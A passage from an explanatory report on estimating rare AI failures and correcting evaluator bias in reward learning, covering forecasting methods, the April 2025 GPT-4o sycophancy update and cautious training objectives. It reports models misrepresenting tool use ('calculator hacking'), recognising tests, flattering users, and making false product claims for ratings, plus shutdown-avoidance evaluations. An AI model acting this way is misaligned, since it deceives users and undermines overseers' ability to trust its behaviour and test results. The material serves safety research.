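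When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulations predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the types of disallowed content covered by both the simulations and OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, the simulations were right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. But the simulations didn't clearly beat a naive forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, they made the better forecast for only 11 of the 20 categories. Rates changed substantially in 11 of the 20, and the simulations made the better forecast for 8 of those.

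The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the measured rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

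A system may also behave differently when it detects a test. In the same study, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

Testing with realistic conversations doesn't solve the problem of sample size. The researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at a rate above roughly 0.003%, which is also the upper limit on the failure rate after 100,000 tests with no failures. With 1.2 billion conversations a week, a behaviour at that rate would occur 36,000 times a week. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing one is 9.5%.

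The comparison after release can't detect errors that the graders make both in the simulation and in real conversations. If they overlook a harm both times, the forecast and the measured rate are both zero, so the forecast looks perfect. Automated audits for new kinds of misbehaviour reduce this risk, but they also depend on an AI model detecting the problem.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

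Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate the risk of rare failures by measuring how close a model comes to failing. Even when one answer to a query is harmless, the query has some probability of producing an answer that contains dangerous instructions, which they call the elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or, for a particular answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

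Testing only one answer per query can miss failures that repeated sampling reveals. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small models with safety training. For each request, they first generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful first answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
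|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models with the same score on the first test differ by 10 percentage points on the second.

To forecast what will happen with more queries, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

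score = −ln(−ln p)

For many kinds of distribution, the highest score rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries. In this invented example, the first two rows come from testing and the last two are forecasts:

| Number of queries | Highest score | Worst query's chance of a harmful answer |
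|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.77 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | −2.08 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.39 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | −0.69 | 1 in 7 |

A tester who took one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing harmful. But the line predicts that among 100,000 queries, one will produce a harmful answer about once in seven attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for forecasting the worst query, however, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make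 a system look safe. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

The method also worked for some harms that don't involve a malicious user. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as acting as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the worst probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where the model had never favoured the harmful option during testing. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from how it acts.

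The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests did. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it doesn't allow for users who change their approach after a refusal. This limit may be serious because *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the chance of severe resource consumption in 12 models and found that the results varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

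*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to make the forecasts more reliable by training a model so that its highest risk scores lie closer to the straight line. The method uses a score's training signal only when following it would lower the risk, because otherwise training could make failures more predictable by making them more common.

### Making failures more common, then correcting for it

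Importance sampling is another way to study rare failures. Testers use a version of the system that fails more often, then give each failure less weight to correct for this. Angell and colleagues make a model more dangerous by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, a technique called activation steering. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one.

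Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the steered model does so once in five. In the simplest case, each harmful answer has a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/5) = 1/2,000. If 500 samples from the steered model contain 100 harmful answers, the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably produce no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues matched estimates from direct sampling in tests with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

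The method can still miss failures that the steered model doesn't produce. If the original model has two equally common ways to fail and the steered version almost always uses one of them, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. When the steered model occasionally produces the other kind of failure, that sample's weight can be so large that the estimate becomes unstable.

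Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate rare failures without a second model. They let the original model write many partial answers, then move most of the remaining effort to those that seem most likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling.

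### Estimating from inside the model

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether one can estimate the chance of a failure without finding an example of it. They tried to estimate how often a particular word fragment would be the top choice of very small models, with one to four layers. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To measure them, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but they gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs or the equivalent.

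Their main method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses the numbers that a model computes just before it chooses its next word. It splits each sample's numbers into two parts and treats the parts as independent, so it can combine every first part with every second part. The 65,536 samples therefore give about 4.3 billion combinations.

Suppose the target output appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 1,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the output appears once in a million inputs, so 65,536 runs have only about a 6% chance of producing it. But each part is unusual in about 66 of those runs, which is enough to estimate how often both would be unusual together.

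This method did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling, for which Wu and Hilton searched for inputs that trigger the output. They still consider the internal approach promising because such a search can be hopeless. If a model's output were a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but estimating how often that output occurs would be easy.

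*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies weaknesses in both approaches. Searching for inputs often finds no example of the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. Assigning zero probability to something that can happen is the same error as in the rarity condition for S-black swans, though here it has nothing to do with human psychology. Recombining parts avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probability because the parts aren't fully independent.

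Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare event in stages. To estimate a probability of one in a million, one could set six levels, each reached by only a tenth of the samples that reached the level before. At each stage, they discard the samples that fall short, copy the rest, and vary the copies slightly. When they counted overestimates and underestimates as roughly equally bad, this method did better than recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well in the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. These were small models producing single word fragments, which is very different from an agent acting over hundreds of steps.

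### Do these estimates help if nobody recognises the harm?

All of these methods need a rule for deciding which outputs are harmful. For most of their experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific answer or of a revealing keyword. Angell and colleagues used an AI judge. Wu and Hilton suggest defining buggy code as code in which GPT-4 finds a bug. If the rule leaves out a harm, better sampling makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still excludes that harm.

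A common output can also have a rare consequence. In the earlier medical example, the system may leave out the drug warning every time, but the omission harms only one reader in 10,000. Likewise, the trained system skips the machine's safety check in nearly every run, but only 2% of those runs end in failure. A method that looks for rare outputs would find nothing unusual in either case. To find the danger, testers need evidence about what happens after the output, such as medical records or logs of machine failures.

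These methods can correct a mistaken belief about how likely a failure is, but they don't help people recognise what would count as one. For example, a developer might believe that a model will never give instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer can still describe that failure exactly, and a forecast can then show that it will probably occur after 100,000 queries.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

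The best-documented case of a failure that such tests missed comes from OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

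The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse. The company presented this as an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the causes.

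Before release, the new model generally did well on automated tests that used fixed sets of questions, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health.

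OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' subjective doubts. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, but later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A larger trial wouldn't have fixed this, because adding more users doesn't remove an error that they share.

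By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing even when metrics look good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

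These changes address several of the weaknesses, but long-term satisfaction is still a judgement by users. Someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may remain satisfied with it for years.

### How many users show signs of crisis?

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. In a given week, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" (quoted in eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*), and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculates that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, these shares amount to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. OpenAI cautioned that the figures are rough, that the groups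 overlap, and that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. People already in distress may turn to a chatbot, and any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic. To establish cause, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and didn't use ChatGPT, or follow the same people over time. The question is also before the courts in California, where a judge is to oversee a group of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT in a single proceeding.

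The estimates also came six months after the sycophantic update, so they don't measure its effects. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental-health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. That reduction measures the model's replies, not how users fared.

A user trial could easily overlook such people. At these rates, a trial with 10,000 typical users would include about 15 who show signs of suicidal planning and seven who show signs of psychosis or mania. If all 15 switched from approving of the model to disapproving, overall approval would fall by only 0.15 percentage points, well within the trial's margin of error.

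### Does the episode fit the hypothesis?

The GPT-4o episode supports part of the black-swan hypothesis. According to OpenAI, a tendency in people's judgements entered the reward, training amplified it, and a trial based on similar judgements favoured release. But the fault was not rare, since it affected ordinary conversations, and it was noticed soon enough that OpenAI began to reverse the update within days. No one had treated it as impossible either, since OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The update therefore resembles the overrated acts described in the previous section more than an S-black swan.

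People probably noticed the flattery partly because it affected so many users. If the model had flattered only the 0.07% of users with signs of psychosis or mania, far fewer people would have complained, and those users might not have complained at all. The experiment with simulated users shows that training can produce such targeted behaviour, but OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that it happened here.

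The break-ins that AI agents carried out in 2026 are not a clearer example either, because nobody has traced them to evaluators' misperception of risk.

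## Can evaluators' judgements be corrected?

Developers can correct an evaluator's mistake if they know the right judgement or can show the evaluator the missing facts. Both are hard when a disaster is rare, and harder when nobody has thought of it. Most of the methods below work on errors that someone can already recognise, but a few could also reveal a danger that no evaluator had in mind.

### Undoing the distortion

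Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent could correct the distortion functions u and w by adjusting them towards a "safe" perception, one that produces no S-black swans. They leave the algorithm for this to future work.

Even developers who knew the curves exactly couldn't always invert them, because every point on a flat stretch has the same output. If w is zero for all probabilities up to 0.5%, a weight of zero could mean any probability from 0 to 0.5%. For a failure with a loss of 1,000,000, the correct value to place on a check could then be anything from 0 to 5,000.

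Developers also have to find the curves by comparing people's perceptions with the true values. Where they know the true values, they can use those instead, so a curve is useful only if it also holds where they don't. The evidence on rare events suggests that it often won't, because people weigh the same risk differently depending on how they learned about it. Suppose developers find that machine operators perceive a 2% risk as 0.5%, and so multiply all small perceived risks by four. If an operator has read the logs and correctly believes the risk is 2%, the correction would raise that to 8%.

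A safe perception of risk is easier to reach than an accurate one. An operator who perceives every small risk as five times its true size never treats one as impossible, so the rarity condition never holds. But that operator would also pay up to 100 for a check worth 20.

### Giving suspect judgements less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Bradley–Terry model but give each comparison its own rationality parameter. An AI judge reads the question, the two answers and the evaluator's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The parameter is then

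β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of about 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets about 0.05.

When a reward model learns from a comparison, it raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other with a force of

β × (1 − P)

where P is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula already gives to that choice. If the two answers start with equal scores, P is 0.5, so the force is about 0.48 for the trusted choice and 0.02 for the suspect one. Neither factor can be negative, so even the most suspect comparison still pushes in the direction the evaluator chose. A lower β weakens a mistake but never turns it into evidence for the other answer.

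The method therefore needs some evaluators who judged correctly. Suppose three evaluators choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β fixed at 1, the biased answer scores 1.1 points higher. If β is 0.05 for the three biased choices and 0.95 for the correct one, the correct answer scores about 2.5 points higher. But if all four choose the biased answer, it scores higher at any positive β.

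It also matters that D depends on which answer the evaluator chose, because treating everyone as unreliable would make the error larger. In the earlier medical example, 73% of evaluators prefer answer A, which lacks the drug warning. If the AI judge lowered β to 0.05 for everyone who compared the two answers, including those who chose B, the reward model would have to score A 20 points above B to match that vote, instead of 1 point.

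Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases, pairing a correct answer to each question with a biased one. They simulated evaluators who usually preferred the biased answer, trained reward models on those preferences, and then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with each reward model. Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

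| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with variable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These are large effects, but the researchers had information that developers would often lack. They chose k and θ using questions with known answers. They also used 20 known examples of each bias to find the types on which the AI judge tended to be wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. The results depended heavily on how well the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, variable β improved the results by more than 80 percentage points over fixed β. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most 1 point.

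Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores and calculated that the changes in β would still help more than they harmed. That doesn't test the more worrying case, in which the judge overlooks the same dangers as the evaluators. The method can't reveal those dangers. If neither knows about a drug interaction, for example, choosing answer A looks perfectly rational and keeps its full weight.

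### Judging after the consequences

An evaluator who rates an answer before anyone acts on it has to predict what will happen, and the answer can distort that prediction. For example, a shop's chatbot can earn a high rating by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the rating later, using a method called hindsight simulation. A simulated customer reads the chatbot's advice and decides what to buy, and a second model simulates the result of the purchase. The evaluator sees that result before comparing answers.

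The simulation must not depend on what the chatbot said, for example because the simulator never reads the conversation. If the simulator is wrong about the world, evaluators will still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't increase those mistakes by making rosier claims. With ordinary feedback, the chatbot's claims can influence the evaluator's predictions, so training can reward the chatbot for making those predictions less accurate.

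Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on 10,000 simulated comparisons in each of three settings: shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger language model played both the customer and the evaluator. They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on its price.

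| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally well until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that later feedback can remove an error that immediate feedback creates, at least when the result is as simple and certain as whether a product has a required feature.

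Rare harms are different, because a single simulated run usually leaves them out. Even a perfect simulator therefore leaves sampling error. If evaluators compare one simulated run of the machine with a check and one without, skipping the check looks better in 98% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 then scores skipping 3.9 points higher than checking, although checking is really 5 points better.

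However, a simulator could cover millions of runs, far more than an evaluator could experience, and show how often the system fails. Evaluators would then read the odds of failure instead of sampling cases, and people are less likely to neglect a rare loss when they are given its odds.

Evaluators may not judge only by results. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people imagine how a course of action is likely to continue and compare it with what else could have been done. They model preferences by regret, which is the expected value of the best available course minus the expected value of the one taken. Skipping the check has a regret of −15 − (−20) = 5 whether or not the machine works, so an evaluator who judges by regret would not rate skipping more highly after a lucky run.

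But regret depends on the evaluator's beliefs. An evaluator who thinks the risk is 0.5% values skipping at −5 and checking at −15, so skipping has no regret and checking has a regret of 10. Kim and colleagues report better results on mathematical reasoning and human preference datasets when they train models this way. Their method changes how a learner interprets a preference but doesn't correct the false belief behind it.

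Hindsight simulation can help correct the false belief, and it could even reveal a danger that no evaluator had considered. A simulator trained on medical texts might show a patient collapsing from a drug interaction that the evaluators had never heard of. But it can only show consequences that it has learned to predict. Liang and colleagues also note that simple simulations may fail to capture complicated chains of cause and effect over long periods.

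### Judging dangers that haven't happened

Ordinary feedback covers only what a system has done, and developers can't let a car crash repeatedly to find out how people rate crashes. In 2020, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues introduced ReQueST, a method that collects feedback on hypothetical behaviour instead. It first learns to simulate an environment from recordings. It then repeatedly searches the simulation for the behaviour whose rating would be most informative, has a person rate it, and updates the reward model.

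ReQueST's search takes a lot of computing. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a person who plays in the simulation and deliberately gets into trouble. In a car-racing game, this took 5 minutes of driving, while ReQueST needed about four hours of computing to generate the examples for its best model. The version with human driving also scored better, though the evidence for the difference was weak (p = 0.06).

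Their second change is to ask for reasons, by having the person watch two short clips and say whether each is safe. If only one is safe, the reward model's target is a 100% preference for that clip. If both are safe, the person picks the better one, and the target is only 75%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, a 75% preference corresponds to a score difference of 1.1 points. No finite difference produces a 100% preference, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. This restores some of the information about severity that is lost when the person only picks the better clip.

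Asking for reasons added less than a second to the average answer. The car trained with these reasons slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone, although it covered less of the track than the best of them. Every method that trained in simulation avoided real accidents during training, whereas an agent that learned by trial and error in the game itself spent about 50,000 steps on the grass.

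Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained in this way prioritise safety. The proof shows only that safety judgements affect the reward model more while its predictions are still uncertain, so the result is likely but not guaranteed. The experiments are better evidence, though they involved a video game and very few people.

The method is most vulnerable to mistakes about safety. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car's performance fell only moderately. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the method still worked with up to about 10% errors but failed above 15%. The two people who labelled the clips disagreed on only about 2% of these safety questions, so careful people can stay well under that limit when the danger is as visible as a car on the grass. If the danger were hidden, their agreement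 would be weak evidence that they were right, because both could miss it.

The method also depends on what is in the recordings. Kazantzidis and colleagues say that these should include past failures or controlled accidents, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. A person exploring the simulation may come across a new combination of familiar hazards, but the simulation can't include a danger that doesn't appear in the recordings at all. The reasons people can give for objecting are also fixed in advance. In the most complex version of the game, people could object to grass, potholes and collisions, and any other objection went into a general category that had no special weight as a safety problem.

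### Choosing what to ask

Besides making comparisons, people can give feedback by approving or rejecting an action, correcting it, or demonstrating a better one. If they are more reliable with one kind of feedback than another, a system could ask for more of that kind. Ghosal and colleagues followed this idea in their earlier work on rationality by estimating a separate β for each type of feedback.

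In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot chooses both which situations to ask about and what type of question to ask. It considers how much it would probably learn, how likely the person is to answer and how much effort answering takes. It doesn't consider how reliable the answer will be, because the method assumes that any answer it receives is accurate.

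In one of their simulations, a robot crosses a room containing vases. Breaking a vase on a carpet is a mild harm, and breaking one on a hard floor is severe. In the simulated tasks where the researchers compared question types, corrections taught the robots to avoid harm with the fewest queries but required constant supervision. Asking which of two actions was safer worked less well alone and better when the robot also received corrections. Choosing between question types as training went on did at least as well as the alternatives, including one based on Ghosal and colleagues' method.

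These results can't show whether reliability matters, because the simulated people never made a dangerous mistake. When they offered an alternative action, they always chose a safe one. Studies with biased people could give a different ranking. Corrections, for example, would be much less useful if the supervisor didn't recognise the harm.

This approach can find a hazard that the designers forgot to list. The robot starts by assuming that everything is safe, but it divides situations into groups and asks a person about at least one from each. A person who sees a vase in the robot's path can object even if the designers never thought about vases. However, the person has to recognise the danger, and the robot must be able to represent it, so a robot that records only vases and carpets can't learn to avoid a cat.

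Developers can also ask evaluators only how bad a failure would be, and take its frequency from the machine's logs. Evaluators' beliefs about how likely the failure is then no longer affect the result. This works for any hazard that already appears in the logs.

### AI critics and debates

An AI assistant can also point out problems before a person decides. In the simplest version, a model writes a critique of each answer. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and try to expose flaws in each other's case. Both methods rely on objections being easier to check than to find. For example, a reader who would never think of a drug interaction can look it up once a critic has named it.

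A critic helps only if it catches errors that the evaluator misses. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, evaluators approved 65% of wrong answers after the model's task-specific training. Suppose a critic finds 35% of the wrong answers, the same share that evaluators reject without help, and evaluators accept every valid criticism. Approval falls to 42% if the errors the critic finds are independent of those the evaluators find, but stays at 65% if they are the same errors.

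Critics can also add errors. A false but persuasive objection can make people reject a good answer. Training a critic on people's approval could make its false objections more convincing, as happened with wrong arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to expose a false claim, but that helps only if the judge can tell which side is right. If both models learned from the same data, both may miss the same flaw.

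None of the experiments in this section tested critiques or debate. The closest evidence comes from Horter and colleagues' AI judge, which helped greatly with biases it could detect but hardly at all with the rest. An assistant that argues with people instead of reweighting their answers might do better or worse.

Assistance could also lead evaluators to overweight rare disasters that they would otherwise neglect. A critique such as "one patient in 10,000 will be harmed" gives them a stated probability. On the 1992 curve, a 0.01% chance of loss gets a weight of about 0.17%, or 17 times its probability, although this extrapolates well beyond the original experiments. A debater could exploit this by raising some remote danger of the opponent's answer. Asking the debaters to compare the risks of both answers would reduce this problem, since most answers have some remote risk.

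Of these methods, critiques and debates perhaps have the best chance of alerting people to a possible disaster that no person has imagined, because an assistant can draw on knowledge that the evaluators and developers lack. This works only if the assistant knows of the danger and has a reason to mention it, and if people then take it seriously.

### Building the value curve into training

Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization in 2024 as a way to train a language model on answers that people have marked simply as good or bad. Its training objective contains a value curve modelled on the one in prospect theory, and Kim and colleagues describe the method as incorporating the responses that the theory predicts. It does not correct the biases that Kahneman and Tversky described, although its name may suggest that it does.

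A correction would invert such a curve to recover the true size of a loss from people's judgements of it. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization instead builds the curve into its objective, so that the objective resembles the way people value things. That may be a sensible way to produce answers that people like, but it does not show whether people have underrated a harm.

The curve also acts on the model's learned reward, which depends on how much more likely training has made an answer, not on how much damage the answer does. The damage affects training only through the label. If people mark both a clumsy answer and a lethal one as bad, the labels are identical, and no curve applied afterwards can recover the difference. If people mark the lethal answer as good, the method trains the model to produce it.

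### When is a departure from expected value a mistake?

All attempts at correction assume that people's choices sometimes misrepresent what they want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that there is a risk of paternalism when an AI judge overrules people's explicit feedback, but reply that their method intervenes only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally.

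That reply works for some biases. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this judgement can't be right, and correcting it doesn't impose anyone's values.

The insurance problem is harder, because paying 15 to avoid an average loss of 10 can be rational. An AI adviser that tried to correct this choice would tell people to go uninsured, replacing their attitude to risk with its designer's. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a bias. Lee and colleagues cite a list that includes regret among the sources of irrational behaviour, while Kim and colleagues treat people's preferences as naturally expressing regret.

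One way to separate errors from preferences is to give people the facts and see whether they change their minds. If an operator skips the check because they believe the risk is 0.5%, and starts checking once they learn from the logs that it is 2%, the first choice was a mistake by their own standards. If they still skip the check, they may mind a failure less than the designer does. The black-swan hypothesis is fairly easy to defend on this point, because it defines irrationality as acting on a false belief, and correcting that belief doesn't change the person's values. The value distortion u is harder to defend as an error, since someone who feels a large loss less strongly than its size suggests may not be wrong about anything.

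Facts don't always correct people's judgements, because choices also depend on how people receive those facts. On the 1992 curves, an operator who reads that the risk is 2% gives it a weight of about 6%, and would pay up to 43 for a check that saves 20 on average. We can't tell from the choice alone whether this is an overreaction to a stated probability or a reasonable dislike of large losses.

The case for respecting an evaluator's attitude to risk is also weaker when someone else bears the risk. The operator may be entitled to take risks with their own machine. But when a paid evaluator isn't bothered by a one-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous drug interaction, it is patients who bear that risk, so developers would need to know what the patients would accept.

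## Can the damage be limited when the learned reward is wrong?

Developers can limit the damage by training a system to be cautious, by handing control to a trusted person or program in unfamiliar situations, or by keeping any single failure small. Cautious training works surprisingly well when evaluators notice a disaster but underestimate how bad it is, though it usually fails when they consider the disaster nearly harmless or impossible. The other approaches depend less on the learned reward but require more resources or protect only against failures that people can survive.

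### Worst-case, risk-sensitive and constrained objectives

Lee and colleagues argue that three common kinds of cautious objective can't deal with black swans. A choice between two policies helps test this argument. Policy A always earns 10, while policy B earns 12 except for one time in a thousand, when it loses 1,000. B averages 10.99, so training that maximises the average picks B.

A worst-case objective ranks policies by their worst possible result, so it picks A. Lee and colleagues object that this leads to absurd caution, such as never putting money in a bank because any bank could fail, or always wearing a mask in case of a pandemic. They are right, because the objective ignores probability. It would pick A even if B led to disaster only once in a billion times. If every policy could lead to someone's death, it couldn't choose between them.

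This objection assumes that the designers listed the disaster among the possible results. If they leave it out because they think it is impossible, B's worst listed result is 12 and the objective picks B. A worst-case objective can therefore be too cautious about the disasters the designers list and give no protection against those they leave out.

A risk-sensitive objective trades average reward against risk. One standard version gives a policy the value

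−(1/c) × ln(average of e^(−c × total reward))

where a larger c means more caution. When c is small, this is close to the average reward minus c/2 times the variance, and many methods penalise variance directly.

A large enough loss adds heavily to the variance even when it is rare, because variance squares each deviation. Policy B's variance is 1,023 with the disaster and zero without it, which contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim that black swans hardly affect the variance because they are rare. Developers who estimate the variance from samples can still miss the disaster, since there is a 37% chance that 1,000 trials of B don't include it.

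Their other objection to variance is stronger. A policy that earns 43 or loses 21 on a coin toss has almost the same average and variance as B, although it can never lose 1,000, as B can. With c = 0.01, the variance penalty gives both policies a value of about 5.9. But the exact formula gives about 6 for the coin toss and −313 for B, so the flaw is in the approximation. Lee and colleagues doubt the exact formula because researchers have shown that it is equivalent to a worst-case objective.

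A constrained objective maximises the average reward subject to a limit, such as "the chance of a loss must be at most 1%". B meets this limit, and would still meet it if the loss were a billion. Lee and colleagues point out that black swans make the limit hard to choose, and suggest constraining particular actions in particular situations instead of total reward. Someone can write a rule such as "never skip the check" without estimating how bad a failure would be, but they have to know that skipping the check is dangerous.

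### Looking directly at the worst results

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over a chosen worst fraction of cases. The objection to variance doesn't apply to it, because it looks only at the bad end of the distribution. For policy B, the worst 1% of cases consists of the 0.1% that end in disaster and another 0.9% that earn 12:

(0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 12) / 1 = −89.2

Policy A's worst 1% of outcomes average 10, so A ranks higher under CVaR. If evaluators scored the disaster as 0, B's worst 1% would average 10.8, and B would rank higher.

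| Objective | A | B, disaster scored −1,000 | B, disaster scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10.99 | 11.99 |
| Worst case | 10 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Variance penalty (c = 0.01) | 10 | 5.9 | 11.99 |
| Exact risk-sensitive formula (c = 0.01) | 10 | −313 | 11.99 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10 | −89 | 10.8 |

In the last column, only the worst-case objective still picks A, and it too would switch if evaluators scored the disaster above 10.

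CVaR can nevertheless tolerate large errors. It picks A as long as evaluators score the disaster below −8, although the true figure is −1,000. If they get the severity right but underestimate the probability, CVaR still picks A as long as they think the disaster happens at least about once in 51,000 times, roughly a fiftieth of the true rate. So it can compensate when evaluators misjudge severity or likelihood, but not when they believe the disaster is impossible, as they must for it to count as an S-black swan.

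Even a score of −8 is hard to reach when the reward is learned from comparisons. If 1% of clicks are careless, as earlier, the reward model would score the disaster only about 4.6 points below an ordinary result. B's worst 1% would then average more than 11, so CVaR would pick B.

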